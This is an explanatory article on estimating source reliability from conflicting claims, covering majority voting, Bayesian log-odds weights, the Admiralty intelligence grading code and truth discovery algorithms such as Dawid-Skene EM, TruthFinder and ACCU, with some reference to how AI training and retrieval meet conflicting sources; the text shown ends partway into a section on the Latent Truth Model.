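# Estimating source reliability when training AI on conflicting claims

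## Why is counting votes not enough when sources disagree?

Estimating a source's reliability means working out how likely its claims are to be true. This is simple with an answer key, because you can count how many of the source's answers match it. It is hard when sources contradict one another and there is no key, which is usually the case on the web and therefore for AI systems that learn from web pages or look things up in them.

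*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) reported that Google's top results for the height of Mount Everest included 29,035 feet, 29,002 feet and 29,029 feet. A majority vote would choose the first figure, which occurred most often, but the survey took the third, from Wikipedia, as the truth.

The different heights given for Everest come from different surveys. A British team arrived at 29,002 feet around 1856, according to The New Daily (2020). A 1954 survey found 29,028 feet, a foot below Wikipedia's figure, and a 1999 expedition, the first to measure the summit with GPS, found 29,035, according to *Mount Everest is more than two feet taller, China and Nepal announce* (Wilkinson, 2020). China and Nepal's joint figure of December 2020 is 29,031.69 feet, so the "true" answer of 2015 is now out of date too. China's previous official height was more than four metres lower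 than the new one, but Oman Observer's *New height of Mount Everest is 8,849 metres* (2020) explains that Chinese surveyors had measured the rock without the snow and ice on top. The height with snow and ice and the height without them are different quantities, so both figures could be right.

A source is anything that makes claims and can be scored for accuracy, such as a web page, a whole website, an informant or an AI model. A data item is a question with a definite answer, such as the height of Everest's snow cap in 2020. A claim is one source's answer to one data item. Source reliability, also called accuracy, is the probability that a claim made by the source is true. Ground truth means answers established independently of the sources being judged.

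Defining the data item precisely removes much of the apparent conflict. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected data in 2011 from 55 websites with stock prices and 38 with flight times, and examined why they disagreed on 25 data items of each kind. For stocks, 46% of the inconsistency came from ambiguous terms (a "dividend" may cover a quarter or a year) and 34% from stale data. Only 11% looked like plain error. For flights, plain error accounted for 56%.

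### Where AI systems meet the problem

Language models encounter conflicting sources during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Each batch of documents slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Documents that contradict each other change the same parameters, and the basic procedure doesn't record which page a fact came from.

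This happens even with a good corpus. For *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 random facts from English Wikipedia, a standard part of training corpora, and had an AI agent search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The agent flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). This is a lower bound because the agent can miss contradictions. In one example, François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to the year of his birth. Researchers can also create such conflicts on purpose. For *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), they continued pretraining a model on pairs of biographies that differed in a single detail,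 to trace how the model recalled both versions.

The other place is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and the model answers from them. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) points out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have search modes of this kind. The model receives the contradictory pages together, usually with their web addresses, so it could in principle compare their sources.

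Online sources often disagree. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) searched Google for questions that earlier annotators had labelled unambiguous, and paid people to read up to ten results for each. About 25% of the questions brought back conflicting answers, with an average of 2.47 different answers each. For example, the results gave the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album as June 2003, July 2011 and the end of the 2010s. The study loosely defined a conflict as any two results that lead to different answers, so some of these pairs may be compatible.

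Deliberate or careless falsehood seems to account for only a small part of the disagreement. Cattan and colleagues sorted 458 search queries by the kind of disagreement in their results and found misinformation in 5, outdated information in 62, and conflicting opinions or research findings in 115. They had picked queries likely to cause trouble, so these proportions don't represent ordinary searches. Questions of opinion also fall outside the problem of source reliability as defined above, because they have no definite answer to score sources against.

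A model's memory can also conflict with the documents it retrieves. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a common division of contradictions into three types: those within the model's parameters, which show up as different answers to rewordings of the same question; those among the retrieved documents; and those between a document and the parameters. According to *ConflictScore* (2026), researchers have studied disagreement among documents less than disagreement between documents and memory.

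### Majority vote

The obvious way to settle a disagreement is to count how many sources support each answer. Liu, Ning and colleagues asked their annotators why they had picked one answer over the others. The annotators most often said that most of the search results supported it, and less often that they trusted the source.

Counting votes has some mathematical support. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often the majority of a jury would be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for a question with two possible answers. The theorem assumes that every juror has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these conditions, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict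 by majority (comparing juries of odd size, to avoid ties), and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

If three independent sources each have reliability 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, which is better than any of the three alone. With five such sources the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with eleven, 92.2%. But when each source's reliability is below one half, the majority is less reliable than a single source. With three independent sources of reliability 0.4, it is right only 35.2% of the time.

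The value of a majority vote depends mostly on whether the sources are independent. If two of three websites copied their figure from the third, and the third is right 70% of the time, then the majority is also right 70% of the time, and adding a thousand more copies wouldn't change that. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* contains the general version, in which voters who all receive the same signal elect the better candidate with the same probability no matter how many of them there are.

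Sources can lose their independence without any copying. Two people who have never met may rely on the same misleading witness, and then they will tend to be wrong together. Sources need to be conditionally independent, which means that, given the true answer, one source's error carries no information about another's. The independence is conditional because good sources will give similar answers when they track the same truth, so only their errors must be unrelated. The Everest pages fail this test because the figure of 29,035 feet goes back to a single expedition, and if its measurement was off, every page that repeats it is off too.

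The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the Condorcet jury theorem in which voters share evidence that is sometimes misleading. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. The limit is the probability that the shared evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way. If many web pages rely on the same flawed survey, counting more of them won't correct its error.

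Counting votes across real websites is fairly accurate overall, but much less so when few sites support the leading value. Li, Dong and colleagues found that the most common value was right for 90.8% of stock items and 86.4% of flight items. When more than half of the stock sites agreed, their value was right 98% of the time, but when only about a tenth of the sites supported the leading value, it was right 43% of the time. Search results may often be closer to the second case, because only 29% of Liu, Ning and colleagues' questions with conflicting results had an answer that at least half of the results supported.

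### Weighing the votes

Condorcet also assumed that jurors are equally accurate, but websites vary widely. The stock sites' accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.97, excluding one that had stopped updating and scored 0.06. The flight sites ranged from 0.43 to 0.99.

With sources this uneven, counting votes can reduce accuracy. A reader who follows one source of reliability 0.9 is right 90% of the time. If she adds two independent sources of reliability 0.6 and goes with the majority of the three, she is right only 79.2% of the time. It would take about forty such sources, without the stronger one, to get back to 90%. Each weaker source is still better than a coin toss, though, so it makes more sense to give their votes less weight than to discard them.

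How much smaller follows from Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Take a yes/no data item, and suppose that yes and no are equally likely before anyone consults a source. Now a source of reliability A answers yes. If the truth is yes, the probability of that answer is A. If the truth is no, it is 1 − A. The answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by A/(1 − A), and an answer of no from the same source would divide them by that amount. For conditionally independent sources, the factors simply multiply:

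odds of yes = (product of A/(1 − A) over the sources answering yes) ÷ (product of A/(1 − A) over the sources answering no)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(odds of yes) = (sum of ln(A/(1 − A)) over the yes sources) − (sum of ln(A/(1 − A)) over the no sources)

So each source should have a vote of weight ln(A/(1 − A)), the logarithm of the odds that it is right, and the side with the larger total is more likely to be correct. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the result to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes under these assumptions. If yes and no are not equally likely at the start, the logarithm of the starting odds is added to the sum. The derivation also assumes that a source is as reliable when the truth is yes as when it is no. With more than two possible answers, the weights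 differ somewhat but still depend on A.

Under this formula, a source of reliability 0.5 has weight zero. A source below 0.5 has negative weight, because one that is wrong 70% of the time on yes/no questions is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, provided the reader reverses its answers. Counting votes is correct when all the sources are equally reliable and better than chance, because their weights are then equal and the formula reduces to a majority vote, the case that *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) derives.

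Suppose one source of reliability 0.9 answers yes and three of reliability 0.6 answer no. The first has weight ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The others have weight ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 each, or 1.22 in total when summed before rounding. A headcount gives no by three to one, but the weighted vote gives yes. The margin of 0.98 corresponds to odds of 8 to 3, or a probability of about 0.73 that the first source is right, down from 0.9 without the dissenters. Six such dissenters would outweigh the first source. If the three dissenting pages were copies of one another, their weight of 0.41 should be counted only once, and the probability would be 0.86.

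### Where the weights would come from

All this assumes that the reader knows A, which web pages don't state. Other properties are easier to observe, but they aren't measures of A.

Popular sources are not always more accurate. In the study by Li, Dong and colleagues, Bloomberg, one of the best-known names in financial data, had an accuracy of 0.83, slightly below the average of 0.86 for all the stock sites. They suspected that it defined some statistics, such as price-earnings ratios, differently from the other sites. By contrast, the airports' own websites had an average accuracy of 0.94 but covered only 3% of the flight data items.

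Relevance is also separate from accuracy. Cattan and colleagues give the example of someone asking when the Titanic set sail. A page reporting that the ship dropped anchor at Queenstown on 11 April 1912 is on the subject and may well be accurate, but it does not answer the question. A clear, well-organised page can also contain a wrong date, as did the encyclopedia table that gave the wrong year for the duchy of Châtellerault.

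Even a well-measured reliability score is an average that hides variation. A site may be accurate on share prices but poor on ratios, and the accuracy of four of the stock sites varied widely over a single month.

The direct way to estimate a source's reliability, A, is to test the source on questions with known answers. If it gets k out of m right, the natural estimate of A is k/m. Berend and Kontorovich show that when the reliabilities are unknown, no decision rule is best for all their possible values. Short tests can also mislead. A source that gets three out of three right has an estimated reliability of 1, which gives it infinite weight. More cautious weights avoid this but make too little use of an excellent source.

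A longer test would help, but every test needs ground truth, which is scarce. Li, Dong and colleagues had no independent record of the correct values when they scored their stock sites, so they took a vote among five popular financial websites, including Bloomberg, and treated the winning values as correct. The accuracy figures for stocks, and the 90.8% for majority voting, depend on that smaller vote.

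Weighting votes by source reliability requires knowing how reliable each source is, but measuring that requires the true answers, which the vote was meant to find. Li, Gao and colleagues' survey covers a family of methods, known as truth discovery, that estimate reliabilities and true answers together. Most of them start from a guess and repeatedly use each estimate to correct the other.

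## How do intelligence services grade sources and reports?

Intelligence officers often have to act on reports that nobody can check in time, and they grade the sources by hand. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) traces one widely used grading scheme, the Admiralty code, to the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty, which developed it during the Second World War. The code gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The table below paraphrases the labels in a ratification draft of *AJP-2.1*, NATO's doctrine on intelligence procedures.

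| Letter | The source is | Number | The report is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | completely reliable | 1 | completely credible |
| B | reliable most of the time | 2 | likely to be true |
| C | fairly reliable | 3 | possibly true |
| D | generally not reliable | 4 | doubtful |
| E | unreliable | 5 | unlikely to be true |
| F | impossible to judge | 6 | impossible to judge |

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) gives longer definitions. A source graded B has provided valid information most of the time, and officers have only minor doubts about its authenticity, trustworthiness or competency. A source graded E lacks all three and has a history of invalid information. The letter therefore covers more than the probability that the source is right, since it also reflects honesty and whether the source is genuine. The number depends on other evidence. A 2 means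 nothing has confirmed the claim but it is consistent with other information on the subject, and a 5 means other information contradicts it.

Suppose an informant whose reports have mostly proved right says that saboteurs have destroyed a bridge, but yesterday's aerial photograph shows it standing. The receiving officer grades the report B5. An analyst at headquarters, who may know nothing else about the informant, then has to judge from that grade how likely it is that the bridge is down. In Samet (1975), *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, US Army captains put the probability that a B5 report is true at 0.31 on average.

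They gave almost the same figure, 0.32, to D4, a doubtful claim from a source that is not usually reliable. But the two codes call for different next steps, which a single probability would not show. An analyst with the B5 report should ask whether the attack came after the photograph, while an analyst with a D4 report should look for a better source.

F is for a source with no record, such as a first-time informant, and 6 is for a report that officers have nothing to compare with. Neither grade means "worst", although each comes last in its column, and an F source may turn out to be excellent. Icard describes experiments in which people placed both grades in the middle, with F between C and D and 6 between 3 and 4. That is a reasonable place to start, but an F should move further than a middling grade after the first check, because one correct report is strong evidence about an unknown source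 but adds very little to a record of a hundred mixed reports.

The grades for reports separate "unknown" from "bad" less clearly. In the definitions that Icard reproduces, a 4 means the claim is possible but there is no other information on it, and a 6 means officers have no basis for evaluating the claim. An officer could defend either grade for the same surprising report.

### How people use the code

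Officers use only a small part of the scale. Baker, McKendry and Mace studied reports from US Army field exercises in 1968, and both Samet and Icard describe their results. Fewer than half of the reports had grades. In 608 of 695 pairs of grades (87%), the letter and the number had the same rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). The source had the better grade in another 75 pairs, and the report had the better grade in only 12. Officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations.

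Much of the clustering comes from a single favourite grade, B2, which accounts for 518 of the pairs. Of the other 177 pairs, 90 (about half) were on the diagonal, although only 5 of the 35 remaining combinations are. Officers may have copied one grade into the other box, but accurate grades would also produce some matching, because good sources send more true reports than bad ones do.

In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's solution 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. A flow diagram that led them through the decision with simple questions did not help. Judging the report seems to have been harder than judging the source, although the school's solution was itself the instructors' judgement.

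Samet studied how 37 captains, who were close to finishing a career course in military intelligence, read the grades. He excluded 12 others whose answers were incoherent. In one task, the captains imagined that the enemy was about to attack one of two camps, and they had one report about each camp. One report always had the better letter and the other the better number. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in a second session two weeks later.

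The captains' probabilities followed the same pattern. Moving from 1 to 5 with the letter held fixed lowered the average probability by 0.61, and moving from A to E with the number held fixed lowered it by 0.28. The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations but assigned different probabilities to the same label. Their figures for "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" both ranged from 0.40 to 0.80.

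Kelly and colleagues describe a further check, using Samet's data, of whether the captains' choices between reports matched the probabilities they gave. Someone who picks an A3 report over a C1 report should also give A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases, the answers conflicted or the probabilities were tied, and the vast majority of the captains were inconsistent at least some of the time. An analyst can therefore introduce noise when interpreting a grade, even if the officer who assigned it made no mistake.

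Kelly and colleagues ran experiments with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts from an online panel. Each participant saw six codes, such as A5 and E1, with no report attached. They rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each code would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings, by similar amounts. A good number raised them more when the letter was also good. The relative weight of the two depended on the question. Three pairs of codes compared a better source (letter) with a better report (number). When asked about trustworthiness, the analysts gave more weight to the letter in all three pairs, and the non-experts did so in two. When asked about accuracy, the analysts rated E1 slightly above A5, but neither group showed a clear preference in any other pair.

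Samet found a much stronger preference for the number, with his captains giving E1 an average probability of 0.75 and A5 only 0.38. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because Samet used plausible reports, while they used bare codes. Using bare codes also limits their own results, because analysts at work always have a report to read. In both groups, accuracy ratings predicted whether participants would use the information, whatever the code. Trustworthiness ratings predicted this only for non-experts judging E5.

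Researchers have also tested whether conflicting grades make people less consistent. When Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) asked participants to judge the same codes twice, answers shifted more for conflicting codes like A5 than for matching ones like A1. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the error measure caused this difference, because it tended to produce smaller errors for answers near the ends of the scale, where people place A1 and E5. They switched to a measure that slightly penalises extreme answers.

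With the new measure, error was lowest for codes whose grades were moderately consistent, such as A3, in both new experiments and in a reanalysis of the 2023 data from 57 participants. Among the non-experts, however, the difference between moderately and fully consistent codes could have been due to chance. Because the result depends so much on the error measure, it is weak evidence in either direction. The fairest comparison is between codes with similar average ratings. In the 2023 data, answers varied less for C3 than for E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 was not statistically significant. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

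### Should the two grades be independent?

NATO instructs analysts to grade reliability and credibility independently. But when Samet gave his 37 captains one grade and asked them to guess the other, 27 expected the letter and the number to match, and 10 treated them as unrelated. In a questionnaire, 24 said they could not truly judge the two independently.

Samet thought the captains had a point. If an officer knows only who sent a report, the best estimate of the probability that it is true is the source's reliability. An absurd report is also a reason to doubt its source.

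The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann have a simple Bayesian model that shows both effects. A source is either truthful, and always gives the right answer, or a randomiser, and answers yes or no by the toss of a coin. Suppose that each kind is equally likely, so that the probability that the source is truthful is 0.5. (The probability that its next claim is true is 0.75, because a randomiser is right half the time.) Now the source asserts something that the reader had given a probability of only 0.01. A truthful source would assert it only if it were true, and a randomiser would assert it half the time, so:

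probability of the assertion = (0.5 × 0.01) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.255

probability that the claim is true, given the assertion = (0.01 × 0.75) ÷ 0.255 ≈ 0.03

probability that the source is truthful, given the assertion = (0.5 × 0.01) ÷ 0.255 ≈ 0.02

The claim is now about three times as likely, but the source's estimated reliability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02. If the claim had started at 0.5, it would have risen to 0.75 and the source would have stayed at 0.5. If the claim had started at 0.9, the source would have risen to 0.64. In general, the source's estimated reliability rises when the claim's starting probability is higher than the probability that a randomiser would assert it, and falls when it is lower.

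So an improbable claim does not always count against its source. That depends on how likely a bad source would be to make the same claim. Suppose a question has a hundred possible answers, all equally likely at the start, and a randomiser picks one blindly. Any particular answer starts at 0.01, as before. But when the source gives that answer, its probability rises to about 0.5, and our estimate of the source's reliability doesn't change. A randomiser would rarely have picked that answer, whereas in the yes/no case it would have said yes half the time.

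If the grades express everything an officer believes after reading a report, they can't be independent. But keeping them separate when passing the report on prevents double counting. Suppose a source that is right 80% of the time answers a yes/no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds that its answer is correct are 4 to 1. If the officer lets the source's good record influence the report's number, and the analyst then combines that number with the source's letter, the analyst counts the record twice and arrives at odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.8.

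The same error occurs in reverse if the officer marks a source down for an implausible report and the analyst then discounts the report for being implausible. To avoid both errors, the letter should summarise the source's record before this report, and the number should summarise the evidence apart from this source's word. The analyst can then combine them once. On this reading, NATO's rule concerns what goes into each grade and is compatible with the Bayesian model. The rule is hard to follow, though. Kelly and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Miron, Patten and Halpin as a sign that officers may use the source's reliability as a cue to the report's credibility.

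Samet recommended replacing the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on all the available evidence. The service would still record each source's reliability and update it as evidence came in. Of his captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 did not. A single number would spare the analyst from having to combine two grades, but it would also make the B5 report about the bridge look the same as a D4 report. Icard keeps both grades, using the number to set a starting value and the letter to adjust it up or down.

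### When plausibility becomes the test

More seriously, Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow warn that judging sources by the plausibility of their claims can entrench wrong beliefs. A reader who believes something false will think better of sources that repeat it and worse of sources that correct it.

Bovens and Hartmann's model shows how this can happen. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a false claim. One source asserts the claim and another denies it, and she initially gives each a 0.5 probability of being truthful. The two reports cancel out, so she remains 90% sure. But the probability she gives to the mistaken source being truthful rises to 0.6, while the probability for the correct source falls to about 0.07.

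The error then affects her judgment on other questions. Suppose the same two sources disagree about something on which she has no opinion. She will give a probability of about 0.77 to the answer from the source that was wrong the first time, instead of the 0.5 she would have given if she had left her opinion of the sources alone.

Her reasoning is sound. If nine in ten of the claims she holds with 90% confidence are true, judging sources this way will help her more often than it hurts. But she is using her own beliefs as the answer key, so she can't use this method to find out when they are wrong. The method also penalizes sources that report surprising truths. If the source whose standing fell to 0.02 made a second, unrelated claim with a starting probability of 0.01, that probability would barely change this time.

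A safer practice is to change a source's grade only after someone has established the truth by other means. In the bridge example, analysts can use the photograph to lower the credibility rating of the informant's report immediately, but the informant should keep the B until someone has visited the bridge. The drawback is that grades change slowly, and may never change on subjects that nobody can check.

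### What AI systems could take from the code

The simplest lesson is to store the reliability of a source and the credibility of a claim in separate fields. The code repository *Admiralty Scale* already provides the grades as machine-readable tags. A retrieval system with both fields could flag cases where a good source contradicts the other evidence, often because the information is outdated or the question was misunderstood. For example, China's old height for Everest conflicted with other figures because it left out the snow.

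AI systems also need a way to record that a source's reliability is unknown. In the weighted vote from the previous section, a source with reliability 0.5 has no influence. If a system gives every new website 0.5, it can't distinguish an untested site from one that got half of a thousand yes/no questions wrong. Storing the number of checked claims beside the estimate would solve this. Samet also suggested rating the same source separately for different categories of information, which would suit a website that is good on share prices and poor on ratios.

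Graders also need to check whether corroborating sources are independent. Older versions of the code defined a rating of 1 as "confirmed by other sources", and Samet asked what an officer should do when a few sources confirm one another on something highly improbable. The definition in Icard requires the other sources to be independent. NATO warns of circular reporting, in which many intermediate units pass on a report from a single source until it seems to come from several. Web pages that repeat one another also make one source look like several, so a system would need to record where each claim originated before counting it as confirmed.

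Numbers would probably serve AI systems better than the code's verbal labels, because trained officers interpret "fairly reliable" so differently. Samet proposed testing such numbers by checking whether, for example, 70% of the reports given a probability of 70% turn out to be true. The experiments by Baker, Samet and Kelly and their colleagues all tested people, so they don't show whether a language model would assign the grades sensibly or give them the right weight.

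Hand grading is also slow. Officers in Baker's field exercises graded fewer than half of their reports, and the web contains far more claims than any staff could read. Truth discovery algorithms automate the grading.

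## How can truth and reliability be inferred together?

Most truth discovery methods work in a loop. The program starts by treating all sources as equally reliable and picks the most likely answer to each data item. It then scores each source against those answers, gives more weight to the sources that scored well, and picks the answers again. It repeats these steps until the results change very little. The survey by Li and colleagues shows that methods built on quite different theories use much the same loop.

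The provisional answers serve as an answer key. Some of them are wrong, but the loop can still work if better sources match the key more often than worse ones do.

### A worked example

Suppose five sources answer six yes/no items. The true answer to every item is yes, but the program doesn't know that.

| Source | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Matches with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
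| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 of 6 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 of 6 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | 4 of 6 |
| D | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | 4 of 6 |
| E | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | 4 of 6 |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | |

The majority is right about the first five items and wrong about item 6, where C, D and E outvote A and B. Scoring sources by their agreement with the majority therefore gives A and B one point too few and the other three one point too many. A and B still score higher, with 5/6 against 4/6.

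If T is a source's estimated reliability, its log-odds weight, ln(T/(1 − T)), is ln 5 = 1.61 for A and B and ln 2 = 0.69 for C, D and E. On item 6 the totals are now:

yes: 2 × 1.61 = 3.22

no: 3 × 0.69 = 2.08

The answer changes to yes, with a probability of about 0.76, and the other five answers don't change. A and B score 6/6 against the new answers and the others score 3/6, which are their true scores.

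The loop worked because C, D and E made most of their mistakes on different items. Only two of them were wrong on each of items 3, 4 and 5, so the majority outvoted them and their scores fell. If all three had answered no to items 4, 5 and 6, the majority would have been wrong on those items. C, D and E would then have scored 6/6 and A and B 3/6, and every further round would have reinforced the error.

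The first round is a majority vote, so ties can also matter. Li and colleagues illustrate truth discovery with three sources that list the birthplaces of six politicians. The sources give three different cities for Mahatma Gandhi, and only the second source is right. On the other five politicians, the second and third sources each match the majority four times. If the program breaks the Gandhi tie at random, the city it picks can determine which of these two sources gets more weight in the next round.

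### Why the scores need smoothing

A perfect score gives a source infinite weight, so once A and B reach 6/6, no number of other sources could outvote either of them on a later item. If A and B disagreed, the program would have to subtract infinity from infinity.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a few imaginary answers to each source's record. With one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, a source that gets k out of m right has:

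T = (k + 1)/(m + 2)

In the first round, A and B now each have T = 6/8 and a weight of 1.10, while the others each have T = 5/8 and a weight of 0.51. Item 6 still flips, by a weighted vote of 2.20 to 1.53. In the second round, A and B each rise to T = 7/8, with a weight of 1.95, and the others each fall to 4/8, with a weight of zero.

*What is truth?* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025) gives 1 as the classic default for the smoothing constant in one common method. A smaller constant makes the loop settle faster, but the estimates may jump around between rounds. A larger one makes the estimates more cautious but requires more rounds or data.

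Imaginary answers reflect an assumption about the sources, and a strong assumption can change the result. Suppose the program adds eight right answers and two wrong ones to every record, assuming that most sources are about 80% reliable. After the first vote, A and B have T = 13/16 and the others have T = 12/16. Item 6 now gets 2.93 for yes and 3.30 for no, so the loop stops immediately with the majority's wrong answer.

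### Dawid and Skene's error rates

The loop above picks one answer per item before it scores any source, so a three-to-two vote counts as much in the scoring as a unanimous one. An older method, from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), avoids this by working with probabilities. Dawid and Skene studied patient records, where nobody may know the patient's true response. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data, in which anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before an operation on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

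Dawid and Skene also replaced the single reliability score with a table of error rates for each annotator (the source, in this setting). In this table, θ(j, k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives the label l when the true category is k. The share of items in category k is π(k). The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between two steps.

The E-step computes the probability that item i belongs to each category k:

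P(i is k) = π(k) × (product over annotators j of θ(j, k, the label j gave)) ÷ (the same expression summed over all categories)

The M-step re-estimates the error rates and the shares from those probabilities:

θ(j, k, l) = (sum of P(i is k) over the items that j labelled l) ÷ (sum of P(i is k) over all the items that j labelled)

π(k) = average of P(i is k) over all items

An item with a 0.7 probability of being a yes counts as 0.7 of a yes item and 0.3 of a no item. Each round either raises the likelihood (the probability of the observed labels under the model) or leaves it unchanged. But the likelihood may settle at a peak that is not the highest, so the result can depend on the starting point.

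A simple version of EM, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", can solve the six-item example. It gives each source one reliability score, treats yes and no as equally likely beforehand, and starts from the vote shares, so item 6 has a 0.40 probability of being a yes. The first M-step gives A and B a score of 0.70 and the others 0.67, a smaller gap than before because the narrow votes now count for less. The probability for item 6 stays at 0.40 after the first round, then rises to 0.65 after the second and 0.94 after the third.

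The full table of error rates helps when a source is biased towards one answer, because a single reliability score would give its yes and its no the same weight. Suppose a source says yes to 95% of the items whose true answer is yes, but also to 60% of those whose true answer is no. A yes from this source multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, while a no divides those odds by 0.40/0.05, or 8, so its no is much stronger evidence than its yes.

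The model has many quantities to estimate. On a four-point scale, each annotator has twelve free error rates, and some categories may contain only a few patients. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper. Their software smooths the rates by adding roughly eight imaginary ratings per true category for each annotator, 60% of them correct. It also includes a simpler model in which all the wrong labels are equally likely, and another that estimates each annotator's rates partly from the other annotators' rates.

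### TruthFinder and similar values

Web sources often give answers that partly agree, such as two overlapping lists of a book's authors. TruthFinder, which Yin and colleagues proposed in 2008, lets such answers support each other. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) presents TruthFinder's formulas alongside those of eleven other methods.

If the sources behind a value err independently, the probability that all of them are wrong is the product of their 1 − T. TruthFinder takes the negative logarithm of this product as the support for the value v:

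σ(v) = sum of −ln(1 − T) over the sources that claim v

It then adds part of the support for similar values, and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1:

σ\*(v) = σ(v) + ρ × (sum of σ(v′) × sim(v, v′) over the other values v′)

C(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−γσ\*(v)))

Here sim measures how strongly one value supports another, ρ sets how much that support counts, and γ reduces the total because the sources may not be independent. A source's new T is the average confidence of its claims.

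Suppose three equally trusted sources, each with T = 0.8, give a patient's height as 175, 176 and 185 cm. Each value starts with a support of 1.61. If ρ is 0.5 and the similarity between 175 and 176 is 0.9, those two values rise to 2.33, while 185 stays at 1.61. One value can also support another without being supported in return. If one bookseller lists two authors for a book and another lists the same two and a third, the shorter list supports the longer one, but not the reverse.

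TruthFinder has no penalty for contradiction. A source that is right half the time on yes/no items adds 0.69 to the support for whatever it claims, when it should add nothing. This matters in the six-item example. With Waguih and Berti-Équille's settings (a starting T of 0.8 and γ = 0.1), A and B score 0.636 after the first round and the other three score 0.630. On item 6, yes then gets a support of 2.02 and no gets 2.98, and further rounds never change the answer to yes.

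### ACCU and the number of wrong answers

Two bad sources will often agree by accident on a yes/no item, because it has only one wrong answer, but they are less likely to give the same wrong birthplace by accident. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) builds this difference into a family of models. One of them, ACCU, assumes that each item has one true value and n false ones, and that a source that is wrong is equally likely to give any of the false ones.

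A source of reliability T gives the true value with probability T and any particular false value with probability (1 − T)/n. Dividing the first by the second, and taking the logarithm, gives the weight of its vote:

weight = ln(nT/(1 − T))

The score of a value is the total weight of the sources that claim it, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. With only one false value (n = 1), this is the yes/no formula. With larger n, even quite poor sources are useful. If there are ten false values, a source that is right only 20% of the time has a weight of ln 2.5 = 0.92, because it is more likely to give the true value than any one false value. The full ACCU model also estimates which sources copy from others and discounts the copied votes.

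The assumption of equally likely errors fails when many people believe the same falsehood. In the table of birthplaces from Li and colleagues, two of the three sources say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, and the second source correctly says Hawaii. Across all six politicians, the first source is right once, the second six times and the third three times. After adding one right and one wrong answer to each record, their reliabilities are 2/8, 7/8 and 4/8. Even with these scores, taken from the true answers, the result depends on n:

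Kenya: (n × 1/3) × (n × 1) = n²/3

Hawaii: n × 7 = 7n

If n is 10, Hawaii is about twice as probable as Kenya. If n is 100, Kenya is almost five times as probable as Hawaii, because under the model two independent sources are very unlikely to pick the same one of a hundred false birthplaces. But the claim about Kenya was a popular rumour, so it is not surprising that two sources agreed on it. Dong and colleagues describe an extension of the model in which some false values are more common than others.

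### The Latent Truth Model and missing answers

ACCU treats a list of authors as a single value that is true only if the list is correct and complete, so a bookseller that leaves out the third author is as wrong as one that invents an author. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) instead splits the list into separate yes/no facts, such as "this person wrote this book", and any number of these can be true.

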